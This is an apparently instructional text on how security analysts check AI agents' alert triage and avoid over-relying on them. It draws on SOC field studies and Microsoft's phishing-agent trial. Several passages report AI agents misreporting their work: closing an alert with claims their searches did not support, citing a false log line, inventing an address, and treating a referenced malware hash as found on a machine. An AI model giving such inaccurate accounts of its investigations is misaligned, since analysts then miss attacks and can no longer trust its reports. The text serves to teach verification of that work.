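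AI drafts were more useful when analysts corrected them. Two analysts who had not taken part earlier compared corrected drafts with the original human summaries and preferred the corrected drafts in 77% of 150 comparisons. But 59% of the drafts needed at least one factual correction, and some analysts found the fact-checking tiring. One also pointed out that writing a summary makes the writer go back over the case and check that everything is consistent. An analyst who only edits a draft may skip that step.

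### Checking a report claim by claim

Suppose an agent investigates an encoded script on a finance department laptop and closes the alert with this report: "The software deployment tool ran the script at 14:05 as part of the monthly update. The script contacted only an internal server. No other laptop ran it, and the user had no failed logins." The analyst can split the report into five claims and compare each with the record of the agent's searches.

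| Claim | What the record contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The deployment tool ran the script at 14:05 | A log entry from the laptop that names the tool | Confirmed |
| It was part of the monthly update | No search for an update schedule | No evidence |
| It contacted only an internal server | A search from 14:00 to 14:10 that stopped after five results | Unproven, because there may have been more or later connections |
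| No other laptop ran it | A search of that day's logs, which 40 of 300 laptops don't send | Unproven for those 40 laptops |
| The user had no failed logins | A search that ended in an error | No evidence |

**Source record.** The analyst should open the original log entry for each claimed event and check that the names, times and numbers match the claim. A citation isn't enough, as the false reference to line 12 shows. If the claim comes from another tool, the analyst also needs the record behind that tool's output.

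When the investigator concludes that something didn't happen, a reviewer first needs to check whether the search ran at all, then whether it used the right field names and how many results it could return. A quick test of an empty search is to use the same query to look for something known to be in the logs, such as the event that set off the alert. If that search is also empty, the problem is with the query or the logs.

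**Time window.** The agent may have searched too short a period or used the wrong time zone. Eilertsen and colleagues' workflow searched the 25 minutes before an alert and the 5 minutes after it. That was long enough to catch a burst of password guessing, but it would miss an attacker who had stolen the password the day before.

The analyst also needs to know which machines were sending logs during that period. The asset database lists the machines that should be there, and searching for any activity from each one will show which ones sent no logs.

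It helps to rewrite each claim that something was not found so that it includes the limits of the search. "No other laptop ran it" becomes "none of the 260 laptops that send logs ran it that day". "The user had no failed logins" becomes "we don't know whether the user had failed logins", and the analyst has to run that search again.

The analyst can then reconsider the verdict using only the claims that passed the checks. The one fully confirmed fact is that the deployment tool ran an encoded script. An attacker who had taken over the tool would have left the same log entry, so the evidence doesn't yet justify closing the alert. The quickest way to settle it may be to ask whoever runs the tool whether they scheduled anything for 14:05.

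## Challenging a verdict with local and technical knowledge

Whoever runs the deployment tool knows whether anyone meant the script to run, which no log on the finance laptop shows. This is local knowledge, an understanding of what is normal and intended in one organisation. It can overturn a verdict, and so can technical knowledge, an understanding of how protocols, software and attacks work anywhere. In *I know my network* (2004), Goodall, Lutters and Komlodi made much the same distinction between the "situated" and "common" expertise of people who look for intrusions.

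### What each kind of knowledge can overturn

In *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou describe an agent they built while working as entry-level analysts in a university SOC. One alert flagged a possible SQL injection, an attack that hides database commands in a web request. The agent classified it as malicious because the rule had matched and VirusTotal, a service that collects results from many security scanners, showed detections. It recommended isolating the machine and blocking the sender. The analyst then told the agent to examine the actual traffic. Someone had requested a picture whose filename contained "Reverse(1)", and REVERSE is the name of a database function. The request contained no database command, so the agent changed its verdict to a likely false positive.

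Anyone who can recognize an SQL injection could have corrected this verdict without knowing anything about the university. The agent's published instructions include inspecting web requests and not relying too much on VirusTotal, but it's unclear whether those instructions were in place when it made this mistake.

Local knowledge can expose an attack that looks technically normal. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs red teams, which attack an organisation with its permission to test its defences. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a team that found a key giving full control of several servers. The key was valid, so the servers accepted every login. The organisation noticed the intrusion because the times and lengths of the logins were unusual. An outside analyst who didn't know the usual pattern would have had no reason to question the logins.

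Analysts need both local and technical knowledge to judge many alerts. In *Supporting intrusion detection work practice*, Goodall, Lutters and Komlodi (2009) describe a typical analyst, a composite of the people they studied, who discards an alert about a web server attack because he knows that the target has no web server. He has to know what the attack needs, which is technical knowledge, and what the machine runs, which is local knowledge.

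Language models are often more useful for technical knowledge than for local knowledge. Practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) valued the models' help with unfamiliar systems, for example with the logs of a wireless controller. But a model can use a local fact only if someone has put it in the model's instructions or in a system the model can search.

### The procedure

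The alert from the finance laptop, which the agent put down to a monthly update, can serve as the example.

1. State the claim that the verdict depends on, in a form that evidence could disprove. "The script was part of the monthly update" is suitable. "The activity is consistent with routine administration" is too vague to test.
2. Form a provisional view from the alert alone and write it down before reading the tool's reasons. (Researchers have tested deciding before seeing the AI's advice as a remedy for over-reliance.)
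3. Open the raw record. Here that means the log entry from 14:05 and the decoded script.
4. Identify the machine and its owner.
5. Check approved changes, including maintenance and authorised security tests. An approval covers only the machines, dates and actions it names.
6. Name the best rival explanation, which is the most plausible way for the verdict to be wrong. Here, an attacker may have taken over the deployment tool.
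7. Seek the fact that would separate the two explanations. An administrator could supply the approved script for comparison with the one that ran.
8. Decide, using only the claims that passed the checks.
9. Record why, including the deciding fact, who confirmed it and what remains unknown.

The fourth step can take several searches. At the university SOC, an alert may show only a public address that the whole network shares. The analyst finds the internal address behind it, checks which device held that address at the time, and then looks up the device's owner. In one published example, the alert used Coordinated Universal Time and the record of address assignments used US Eastern time, which was five hours behind. An analyst who missed the difference could have traced the alert to the wrong person's laptop.

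Analysts can most easily waste time at the seventh step, by gathering evidence that doesn't change the probability of an attack. They would expect a log entry naming the deployment tool whether the update was genuine or an attack, so finding ten more such entries would not help. But suppose a match with the approved script is 50 times as likely for a genuine update as for an attack. By Bayes' rule, finding a match would then cut a 5% chance of an attack to about 0.1%.

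Some evidence suggests that a fixed procedure helps. *‘Give Me Structure’* (Kersten, Mulders and colleagues, 2023) tested a 13-step checklist with ten junior analysts at a commercial SOC. The steps covered the rule behind the alert, related alerts, the affected machine and evidence of an attack. On alerts that deserved escalation, the five analysts with the checklist were right 39 times out of 44 (88.6%), and the five without it were right 29 times out of 44 (65.9%). On harmless alerts, each group was right 53 times out of 56.

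The improvement is large, but the groups were small and recruits weren't assigned to them at random. The first five recruits received the checklist and extra training, and the next five received neither. Two people in the second group also made nine of its 15 errors on the alerts that deserved escalation.

### When to stop and escalate

An analyst should escalate immediately if the raw record shows an attacker at work, for instance moving from one server to another, because finishing the remaining steps first would give the attacker more time. The analyst can look up the owner's name and the approved changes afterward.

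In less urgent cases, the analyst should stop when they can't get the separating fact. It may be in a system that Tier 1 can't open or a log that nobody collected, or the owner may not answer within the time the SOC allows. At the university, Tier 1 analysts are students with less access than Tier 2, so some tickets have to be escalated to Tier 2 for this reason alone. The analyst should record the rival explanation and the missing fact in the ticket, so that the next analyst can start with the seventh step.

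Some escalations will turn out to be unnecessary. One analyst in the checklist experiment escalated a scan because they could not see how the target had behaved afterwards. Nearly all the other evidence pointed to a harmless scan, and the analyst wanted a senior colleague to confirm it. This counted as an error in the experiment, but it can still be a sensible choice, since an unnecessary review does much less harm than a missed attack. If the same log is missing every week, though, the SOC should start collecting it.

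### An AI companion in a university SOC

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studied a later version of the university agent in daily use. Two doctoral students worked as Tier 1 analysts during about 14 months of fieldwork and developed the agent, called the Companion, to fit the job. Given a ticket, it checks outside addresses, tries to identify the internal machine and its owner, and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommendation. It can't change anything on the network. For the last four months, some of the more experienced analysts could use it whenever they wanted.

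The researchers compared the Companion's drafts with the final reports that six analysts filed on 108 tickets. Three of the analysts handled 100 of the tickets. Two researchers coded what happened to each draft and agreed on 99% of the decisions they made independently.

Analysts sometimes reused the draft's text without accepting its conclusion. They kept at least part of the text in 98 tickets (91%) and wrote the other ten reports themselves, but filed the same verdict as the draft in only 72 tickets (67%). In 34 tickets (31%), they deleted the recommended action and recommended none, yet kept nearly as much of the text as in the other tickets.

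The paper's totals imply the following breakdown of verdicts:

| Companion's draft verdict | Closed as benign | Closed as uncertain | Closed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Analysts lowered 34 verdicts, raised only two, and accepted every benign draft. (The lowered verdicts overlap with the 34 struck recommendations but are not the same set.) A wrong benign draft is the most obvious way for this tool to contribute to a missed attack, and the study couldn't have detected one because nobody independently reinvestigated those tickets.

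Four of the seven malicious drafts that analysts closed as benign concerned incoming traffic that the firewall had already dropped. The traffic came from large cloud providers and matched signatures for malware control. The analysts gave more weight to the fact that it was blocked than to its contents, which the Companion's drafts emphasized. The disagreement was partly about whether a failed attempt counts as malicious. If the blocked traffic had been outgoing, it would still have needed an explanation.

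#### Why screenshots mattered

At first, the Companion reported the results of its lookups as text. In more than four weeks, analysts used it on only three tickets, and one analyst insisted on repeating every lookup by hand. The text was correct, but a language model can invent a scanner result that looks like a real one, so analysts could only check the results by repeating the lookups.

The researchers then made the software capture the web page behind each lookup and attach the image to the draft. The lookup software had to supply the images because the model could produce only text. Analysts already put such screenshots in their own reports, and reviewers expected them. Analysts kept at least some of the Companion's screenshots in the final reports for 95 of the next 105 tickets. By the last four weeks of the deployment, they were using the Companion on nearly half of the SOC's tickets.

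The screenshots probably explain much of the change, but three earlier tickets are a poor baseline, and the Companion also changed in other ways, such as letting analysts write their own instructions for it. The median draft kept 98% of its text when an analyst had written the instructions and 70% under the original ones. Much of that difference may reflect layout and style. A report written from scratch scored about 50% on the same measure, because it shared names and addresses with the draft.

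A screenshot shows where a result came from. It doesn't show that the Companion looked up the right thing.

#### What the study cannot show

The 67% is not an accuracy rate. Analysts chose which tickets to give the Companion and may have picked ones they expected it to handle well. They also saw its draft before filing their own verdict, and the draft may have persuaded them to agree. Even when they disagreed, the study had no independent answer to show who was right. Banstola and colleagues suggest having independent analysts redo some of the tickets. Those analysts would have to work without seeing the drafts. A test with staged attacks would also be useful because the right answers would be known.

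The researchers built the tool they were studying, and a company's SOC may see different alerts. The three main users thought it saved them roughly 30% to 50% of their time, but nobody had timed them without it. In the earlier paper, Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou timed the researchers on eight tickets, each done once by hand and once with the agent. The agent cut the total time by 56% on the four tickets they had already done by hand, but by only 4% on the four where they used the agent first. Familiarity with a ticket evidently affected the times a lot, so the true saving is hard to estimate from so few tickets.

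### Two tickets, step by step

#### The Cloudflare tunnel

A Cloudflare tunnel makes a program on a private machine reachable from the internet through a temporary web address. A student might use one to show a friend an unfinished website, but attackers also use tunnels to control infected machines. The university's monitoring flagged any connection to an address with the tunnels' usual pattern of four common words followed by "trycloudflare.com".

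The alert supports only the claim that a machine contacted such an address. The Companion's verdict of "uncertain" is a sensible provisional view. The raw record contains the address but not the encrypted traffic. An analyst should copy the address from the log, because on one tunnel ticket the Companion named an address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. The analyst on that ticket discovered this by asking where the address had come from.

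The next step is to find the machine and its owner. If it's a student's own laptop, there will probably be no approved change to check, since students don't need the university's approval for every program they run. The strongest alternative explanation to a student project is that malware opened the tunnel. In practice, analysts settled these alerts using the local base rate, because they knew that students on this network commonly set up tunnels. Of the 26 uncertain drafts that analysts closed as benign, 15 concerned this signature. The Companion's reasoning was sound, but none of its tools could supply the base rate.

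How far to rely on the base rate depends on how many earlier cases someone confirmed. Even if the SOC had confirmed that all 15 were harmless, the true share of attacks among such alerts could plausibly be as high as 18%. The analysts' experience presumably went well beyond these tickets, but the study doesn't measure it. The SOC could improve the estimate with little effort by asking a random sample of students whether they had started the tunnels.

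The base rate also applies only to student devices. If the lookup led to a payroll server, student habits would be irrelevant and there should be an approved change. Without one, the analyst should escalate.

#### The malware hash

The second ticket concerned a Windows machine that had contacted a harmless website that shows visitors their public internet address. Malware that steals information also uses such sites, so a rule flags these connections. The alert linked, as background, to a VirusTotal page about one such malware program, identified by its hash (a short code calculated from a file's contents). The Companion's draft treated this malware as if it had been found on the machine, although the same draft included the result of a search for matching program activity there, which had found nothing.

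An analyst who tries to state the draft's claim will find two: that the machine contacted the website, and that the malware was on the machine. The raw record confirms the first. The malware's hash comes from the alert's list of references, and no log connects it with the machine. The Companion had looked up the hash on VirusTotal, so a screenshot of the result would have been genuine, but it would not have shown that the malware was on the machine. An analyst needs only technical knowledge to see this.

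After identifying the machine and its owner, the analyst should check whether anyone recently installed software that looks up its own public address. The draft's verdict was malicious, and the alternative is that an ordinary program made the request. To distinguish between these explanations, the analyst needs to know which program made it. The empty search doesn't answer that unless it covered the right logs. On one ticket, an analyst told the Companion that a search had found nothing because it covered only one type of log.

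The analyst closed the ticket as benign, and Banstola and colleagues count the draft as the only clear Companion error among the seven outright conflicts. Discarding the hash removes the reason for suspecting that malware, but it doesn't prove that the machine is clean. If there were no related alerts, an accurate record might read: "Closed as benign. The hash came from the alert's references, and no log shows the file on this machine. We did not identify the program that made the request." If the machine handled payments, not knowing which program made the request would be a good reason to escalate instead.

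### Testing a claim that something is normal here

Tsegai and colleagues point out that analysts can dismiss a benign trigger only after checking the local context. But analysts can get used to ignoring a type of alert that is occasionally real. In the checklist experiment by Kersten and colleagues, one alert about possible malware relied on a JA3 hash, a fingerprint of how a program opens an encrypted connection. Harmless programs can have the same fingerprint, and the SOC's JA3 alerts were usually false. This one came from a staged attack, but two analysts without the checklist dismissed it. Analysts with the checklist, including one who remarked that JA3 was "never interesting for us", found a related malware alert involving the same address and escalated it.

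Another analyst dismissed an alert about malware control traffic because the connection contained only ten packets, well under the SOC's cutoff of 50. That cutoff was for password guessing, where a successful attack usually takes many attempts.

Attackers also try to make their activity look normal. *Joint Guidance Identifying and Mitigating LOTL* warns about attackers who use tools already installed on a system to blend in. In a 2023 test of a US federal agency, a CISA red team disguised its software as splunkd, a legitimate program that forwards logs. The two programs were in different folders, but the system's command log recorded only the program name. An analyst who relied on knowing that splunkd always runs on that server would have missed the attack.

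A challenge to a verdict should make a narrow claim that an analyst can check, such as "This laptop's mail program contacts this address every morning." A broad claim like "JA3 alerts are noise" would excuse almost any JA3 alert. One university analyst told the Companion that nothing ending in the university's own domain was malicious, but that would include a university server that an attacker had taken over.

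Analysts can look up an alert's history when challenging a verdict. In *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert*, Kersten, Beelen and colleagues listened to five junior analysts think aloud through 400 investigations. The analysts often remarked that an alert was common, but they searched the SIEM only once to see how often it had occurred. The researchers later gave four other analysts a tool that could run this search with a click. Those analysts gathered information about past or related alerts in 89% of investigations, compared with 48% in the first group. The comparison didn't establish whether their verdicts improved.

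The number of past alerts matters less than how many someone confirmed as harmless. If 200 tickets were all closed with "same as last time", there may have been only one real investigation, or none.

An analyst can challenge a verdict by comparing the details of the activity with a confirmed case. The useful details are those an attacker might not have copied, such as a program's full path, the account that started it, its destination, and how long it ran. The stolen server key was valid, but the times and durations of the logins revealed the red team. Such comparisons need a baseline free of attacker activity. The red team at the federal agency went undetected for about five months, so a baseline built from that period would have included its activity.

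Asking the owner also helps, preferably by phone, since an attacker who controls the account could answer an email. "What did you run at 14:05?" is a better question than "Was that you?", because a busy person may just say yes to the second.

**Analysts should check that an approval still applies.** In CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, the red team got in through a web shell, a hidden page that lets someone run commands on a server. It was probably left over from earlier authorised testing, and the organisation's defenders didn't know it was there. An analyst who traced it to that testing would have explained it correctly, but anyone who found the page could still have used it.

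*REFINE* (2026) criticises triage systems that treat an organisation's criteria as fixed even though those criteria change over time. A SOC that writes down what is normal should therefore give each entry a reason, an owner and a review date. It should also retest an entry when the machine's purpose changes or the person who vouched for the activity leaves.

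## Presenting AI advice so that analysts catch its errors

Phoning an owner or looking up past cases takes effort, and an analyst who already believes the AI's verdict has little reason to do either. How a tool presents its advice can therefore affect how often analysts catch its mistakes.

Over-reliance means believing a wrong verdict, and under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring output that was right. One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's advice more weight than it deserves. In an error of commission, someone acts on wrong advice, for example by blocking an employee's account because an agent labeled a harmless login malicious. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the tool gave no warning, for example when a detector misses an infected laptop and nobody checks it.

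Closing an alert about a real attack because an agent called it benign has features of both. The analyst follows wrong advice, so nobody responds to the attack.

### How an explanation can hide an error

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) includes a sample explanation that Microsoft's phishing agent wrote for an email it judged harmless. The explanation cites professional branding, an unsubscribe option and the absence of suspicious requests. A competent phishing email could have all of these, so an analyst who confirmed every one would still not know whether the verdict was right. The explanation also mentions, but dismisses, that the sender had never written before and that the domain's reputation was unknown. It doesn't name the domain or give the analyst anything else to look up.

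An explanation like this makes a verdict more convincing whether or not the verdict is right. It makes it seem that someone has already checked the email, and it gives the analyst a harmless reading before they have formed a view. An explanation is more likely to reduce agreement with wrong verdicts if it includes a claim that analysts can check quickly and that would probably be false if the verdict were wrong. One such claim is "The link leads to the company's own login page", which an analyst can check in seconds by comparing two addresses.

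Average accuracy doesn't show whether an explanation helps analysts catch a tool's errors or just makes them more likely to agree with it. If analysts are right 80% of the time on their own and a tool is right 95% of the time, analysts who always copy the tool will improve to 95% but miss all of its errors. A useful study has to include some wrong verdicts and report separately how often people agreed with them.

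### Microsoft's randomised trial

Bono's trial did this. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent, so the company was testing its own product.

The trial randomly assigned 167 security analysts from outside Microsoft to three groups. Each analyst judged whether 25 emails were malicious. The 52 analysts in the control group saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI. The 56 in the aware group first saw the emails that the agent had flagged as malicious, and they could see its verdict on each email and open its explanation. The 59 in the blind group saw the emails in the same order as the aware group but didn't know that an AI had sorted them. Pay depended on speed and accuracy, and analysts earned four points for correctly identifying a malicious email and one for a harmless email.

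The emails came from a set of 93 reported by Microsoft employees, 11 of them malicious. The agent had classified all 93 correctly, so Bono created errors by reversing some verdicts. For example, a malicious email that imitated Microsoft 365 received a "benign" verdict and an explanation borrowed from a genuine Microsoft 365 email. Each analyst's queue contained one malicious email with a false benign verdict and one harmless email with a false malicious verdict. The verdicts on the other 23 emails, four of them malicious, were correct.

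| Email and agent's verdict | What the table counts | Aware group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correctly flagged | Analyst called it malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, correctly dismissed | Analyst called it harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, wrongly flagged | Analyst called it malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious, wrongly dismissed | Analyst called it harmless | 46% | 17% |

The most important result is in the last row. Analysts who saw the agent's false benign verdict missed 46% of these attacks, compared with 17% for analysts working without AI. Each analyst saw only one such email, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but a simple calculation gives a range of 12 to 46 percentage points.

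The agent's benign verdicts made analysts more willing to call an email harmless, whether or not it was. Agreement rose by 21 points when the agent was right and 29 points when it was wrong, so there is no sign that the advice helped analysts tell correct benign verdicts from incorrect ones.

Some of this agreement may have been reasonable. Bono had told the aware group that benign verdicts were right about 95% of the time, which was true of their queues. Leaving speed aside, calling an email malicious improved an analyst's expected score only if the chance of an attack was above 20%. An analyst who started from a 5% chance therefore needed evidence about five times as likely to appear in an attack as in a harmless email to justify overruling the agent. In a real SOC, where a missed attack can be far worse than four needless reviews, weaker evidence should be enough.

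The order of the emails may also explain part of the gap. The aware group always reached the wrongly dismissed attack after the five emails the agent had flagged, when they may have been tired or assumed the rest were harmless. The blind group saw the emails in the same order without the verdicts, so its miss rate would show how much the order mattered, but the paper doesn't report it.

Bono's conclusion that analysts did not rubber-stamp the agent's malicious verdicts is too strong. Bono bases it on the lack of statistically significant differences in the first and third rows, but for harmless emails that the agent wrongly flagged, the data are compatible with anything from a 13-point fall in wrong agreement to a 25-point rise.

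At these rates, both groups would find about four of the five malicious emails in a whole queue, but the aware group would raise about three false alarms and the control group about seven. The agent therefore reduced false alarms without changing how many attacks analysts found, but the attacks they missed were more often ones the agent had also missed.

#### The productivity gain

The trial's headline result is that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute of their time. To calculate this, Bono assumed that the agent closes every email it judges benign and analysts review only the rest, which is how the product normally works. Nobody in the trial worked that way, so Bono used the aware group's results on the flagged emails, although that group had reviewed all 25.

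The 6.5 also assumes that the agent makes no mistakes and that about 12% of emails are malicious. With 20% malicious and the error rate that Bono had planted, the gain was 3.1 times. In both cases, 83% of the improvement came from skipping the emails that the agent had dismissed, and only 17% from seeing its verdicts and explanations. On the full queue, the aware group took about 50 minutes and the control group about 57, a difference that could easily be chance. (The paper labels these times as seconds per email, but they fit its other figures only as minutes per queue.)

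Bono argues that over-reliance is a reason to let the agent close emails it judges benign without review, since analysts mostly agree with it anyway. But the aware group caught 54% of the attacks that the agent had wrongly dismissed, and nobody would have caught these without review. At the trial's speeds, reviewing the 20 dismissed emails took a little over an hour for each attack caught. That could be a good use of an analyst's time if a successful phishing email leads to a serious break-in.

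### Explanations that analysts rarely opened

An explanation can affect over-reliance only if analysts read it. In a 2022 pilot study, *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations*, Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues added a SHAP chart to software that 11 analysts used in their daily work. The chart showed the ten features that had most influenced a classifier's labeling of a PDF or file with macros as malicious or benign. The researchers logged the analysts' actions for 36 days before the change and 43 days after it.

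The classifier raised 2,834 alerts in that time, and analysts escalated 17 of them. Before the change, analysts opened the older explanation for two of the nine alerts they escalated. After it, they opened the new chart for two of the eight they escalated.

The chart was in a collapsed menu in a separate program, and some analysts had missed the training session. They could often get an answer faster from the file itself or from other tools. They also seemed to trust the classifier already and did not want to examine how it worked. Three people who maintained such models were more interested, but all wanted to see the classifier's confidence, which the chart left out.

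The paper reports that the explanations did not improve accuracy, but it has almost no evidence on that question. Nyre-Yu and colleagues compared the analysts' decisions with the classifier's output rather than with independently confirmed answers. In three of the four cases where someone opened an explanation, the analysts agreed with the classifier, and in the fourth the classifier was uncertain. The study shows that analysts seldom used the explanations, but it does not show whether using them would have improved their decisions.

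In interviews, SOC staff were more positive about similar displays. For *Towards XAI in the SOC* (2022), Eriksson and Grov showed ten of them two alerts about network scans, one from a hand-written rule and one from a neural network. They presented the neural network's alert without an explanation, with a LIME explanation and with a SHAP explanation. One interviewee liked that the explanations listed features "I never would have thought of checking". But as a group, the interviewees saw no time advantage over the rule, and many wanted to know more about how the model worked in general.

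The researchers measured opinions, not accuracy. An unfamiliar feature can be a warning sign as well as an insight. One of the three features in the SHAP table was a time-to-live value of 254, and a detector in Jacobs and colleagues' tests used the time-to-live field as a shortcut. An analyst who treated this value as a new clue might have learned a quirk of the training data.

### Comparisons of explanation formats

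*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four ways to explain an AI's recommendation. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students with a security background each judged 16 simulated alerts, four in each format. One format, called counterfactual, showed what would have changed the recommendation. Another, the combined format, showed a confidence bar and gave written reasons on request.

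| Format | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Workload (0 to 100) | Changed first judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 12% |
| Written reasons | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 18% |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 19% |
| Confidence and written reasons | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 23% |

Participants' accuracy did not differ significantly between the combined format and the counterfactual, but they found the counterfactual more tiring. Written reasons were the quickest to use, and Rajhans reports that novices sometimes accepted them uncritically.

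The study had no condition without an explanation, so it can't show whether even the best format was better than none. It also doesn't report how often the AI was wrong or how people did on those alerts. If the recommendations were mostly right, the most persuasive format would have scored well even if it also made the wrong ones more persuasive. Rajhans describes the changes of mind in the combined format as "justified", but the paper's definition counts every change, including changes from right to wrong. The results for analysts and students are not separate either. (Rajhans works at Palo Alto Networks, a security company.)

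A different approach is to show users selected evidence without recommending an answer. Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBuddy*, tested an assistant of this kind, which picks out the features most relevant to an alert and shows how each counts for or against every type of attack. Of the 13 people who tried it, 12 had never used an intrusion detection system.

With all the features on display, participants classified 34 of 52 alerts correctly (65.4%). With only the assistant's selection, they classified 45 of 52 correctly (86.5%) and took 142 seconds per alert instead of 187. Accuracy rose by 21.1 percentage points, which the paper's abstract misreports as a 21.1% improvement. Seven of the 11 additional correct answers were for harmless traffic that was hard to distinguish from an attack, which nobody had classified correctly with all the features on display.

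Participants rated their trust in the AI's explanations in both conditions, so they evidently had explanations in both, and the improvement seems to come from narrowing down the evidence. This fits with Moosmann and colleagues' finding that analysts in a real SOC overlooked facts that were already in their logs. Accuracy fell back to 65.4% when participants could switch between the selected evidence and the full set, but this condition always came last, so they may have been tired. The assistant had also learned from simulated analysts which evidence to select, so a test with real analysts could turn out quite differently.

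In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) let people question a language model before they decided. The study reports 58 participants, all treated as non-experts, though a few people took part in both of its tasks. In one task, 34 people each judged six emails, three alone and three with help from Llama 2. In the other, 24 people with some computer science background each judged four samples of network traffic, two alone and two with help from GPT-4, which, like Llama 2, is now an old model.

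With the model's help, recall rose from 91% to 94% on phishing emails and from 59% to 75% on intrusions. Precision rose by about four points on the emails and about five on the intrusions. In the intrusion task, everyone worked without the model first, so practice may account for some of the improvement on that task.

| Effect of the model's advice | Phishing | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected a wrong answer | 14 | 14 |
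| Replaced a right answer with a wrong one (over-reliance) | 3 | 5 |
| Was right, but the person kept a wrong answer (under-reliance) | 8 | 6 |

Under-reliance was more common than over-reliance in both tasks. But only 9% of the model's replies about emails and 13% of those about intrusions were wrong, which left few chances for over-reliance.

In the phishing task, the odds that people followed the advice were nearly five times as high when the model sounded definite. People were also more persuaded by wrong advice when it sounded confident, and they sometimes ignored correct advice that sounded cautious. The researchers didn't assign the wording at random, though, so part of the effect may come from clear-cut emails that led the model and the participants to the same answer.

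### What practitioners report

Security staff regard over-reliance as a serious problem. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* reports interviews, held between January 2025 and April 2026, with 25 practitioners from 17 organisations who rated five risks of language models. Over-reliance got the highest rating in almost every interview, above invented facts and leaked data. The title comes from a security chief who had worried about false alarms and now worried about attacks that an over-trusted model might miss.

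The interviewees mostly blamed working conditions and habit. Tired analysts with long queues accept the AI's answer as a shortcut, and sharing a decision with an AI can make them feel less responsible for it. One SOC manager described how people skip a review once because the tool has been working well, then skip it again, until the model is making more and more of the decisions without anyone noticing. A few interviewees admitted that they didn't always check the output.

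They disagreed about explanations. Many wanted reasons and sources so they could verify an answer. One objected that cited sources are not always reliable, and another had seen models give sound reasoning for wrong conclusions. Rastogi and colleagues found that analysts would accept a less accurate tool if its explanation seemed relevant, which gives some support to the sceptics.

Interviewees also thought that inexperienced analysts trust AI more. Bono's trial gives a reason to be cautious about this view, as analysts with less than a year's experience had a recall eight to nine points higher than the others. This may be because junior staff handle more reported phishing in their daily work. The recall figure covers malicious emails in general, so it doesn't show who was more easily misled by a wrong verdict.

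*Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 892 Reddit posts about language models in security work, written between December 2022 and September 2025. Of the 58 opinions on reliability, 55 were negative, while 54 of the 64 on efficiency were positive. One poster reported that triage time had fallen from about 45 minutes to under two. Another complained that the team spent nearly four times as much effort correcting the model as dealing with incidents. The researchers couldn't verify the posters' jobs, and people with strong opinions are probably more likely to post, so these counts can't be used as error rates.

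The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, asked 536 practitioners how often an AI security tool had led their team in the wrong direction over the past year. Bromiley (2026), in *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*, reports the answers:

| Times misled in the past year | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Never | 32% |
| 1 to 5 | 23% |
| 6 to 10 | 20% |
| 11 to 20 | 13% |
| More than 20 | 9% |

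These are also not error rates, because the survey doesn't report how many times each team used its tools, and twenty bad answers could come from 100 uses or 50,000. Respondents could count only the mistakes they had noticed. Only 25% tracked recall, so some of the teams that answered "never" may have missed attacks without knowing it. Even so, 37% were confident in letting AI triage alerts without human review. Microsoft is one of the survey's sponsors (SANS Institute, 2026), and Bromiley works at another security company.

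The interviews have the same problem, because practitioners can describe only the AI mistakes that someone caught. Bono could measure the uncaught ones because the right answers were known in advance. But the trial covered only phishing emails, and the miss rate could differ for other alerts, such as those the university's Companion handled.

### Ways to reduce over-reliance

#### Deciding first

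An analyst can record a verdict before seeing the AI's. None of the studies above compared this with ordinary AI advice, but Bono's control group, which worked without the agent's verdicts, hints at what it might achieve. Those analysts caught 83% of the attacks that the agent had wrongly dismissed, but they also mistook 35% of the emails it had correctly dismissed for attacks. If analysts in a similar queue decided first, they would dispute about eight correct benign verdicts for every wrong one they caught.

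Asking analysts to decide before they see the agent's answer achieves nothing if they simply switch to that answer when the two disagree. After a disagreement, a SOC could require analysts to name the evidence that changed their mind, or ask a colleague to look at the alert without seeing either verdict.

Singh and colleagues cite research in which delaying an AI's recommendation reduced over-reliance, but warn that the delay may also lead experienced analysts to reject good advice. The delay also adds time, so it makes most sense for alerts where a wrong dismissal would do serious harm.

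#### Showing evidence before the verdict

*ContextBuddy* comes closest to testing this idea, but nearly all its participants were beginners, and it never showed them the verdict. Rajhans's study did include analysts, but its highest-scoring format showed a confidence bar first and the reasons on request, which is roughly the opposite approach. Neither study compared showing the same evidence before a verdict with showing it after.

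It is still easy to try a report that begins with the original log entries and the searches that failed, and ends with the verdict. However, an agent that has already classified an alert as benign may select evidence that supports that classification. Analysts therefore need a way to open the full record, even though *ContextBuddy*'s participants did worse when they were shown everything.

#### Showing what is unknown

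General warnings probably don't help much. Nath and colleagues cite earlier research in which notices such as "this model may make mistakes" had little effect on experts. The aware group in Bono's study knew that about one benign verdict in 20 was wrong but still missed 46% of the wrongly dismissed attacks.

Naming a specific gap is more useful because the analyst can act on it. From the notice "The mail logs for this hour were unavailable," the analyst knows which search to repeat. Rajhans recommends similar notices, such as one stating that the training data did not include a certain type of device. However, Rajhans tested only confidence displays, which had the lowest accuracy of the four formats.

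Too many notices could lead analysts to rely too little on AI advice, since some of Tariq and colleagues' participants ignored advice that was correct but cautious. A tool should therefore prominently show the gaps that could change the verdict and leave the rest in the record. Bromiley, interviewed for Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks turns out to be a skeptical human*, similarly advised analysts to verify "in proportion to what being wrong costs you".

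#### Planting known errors

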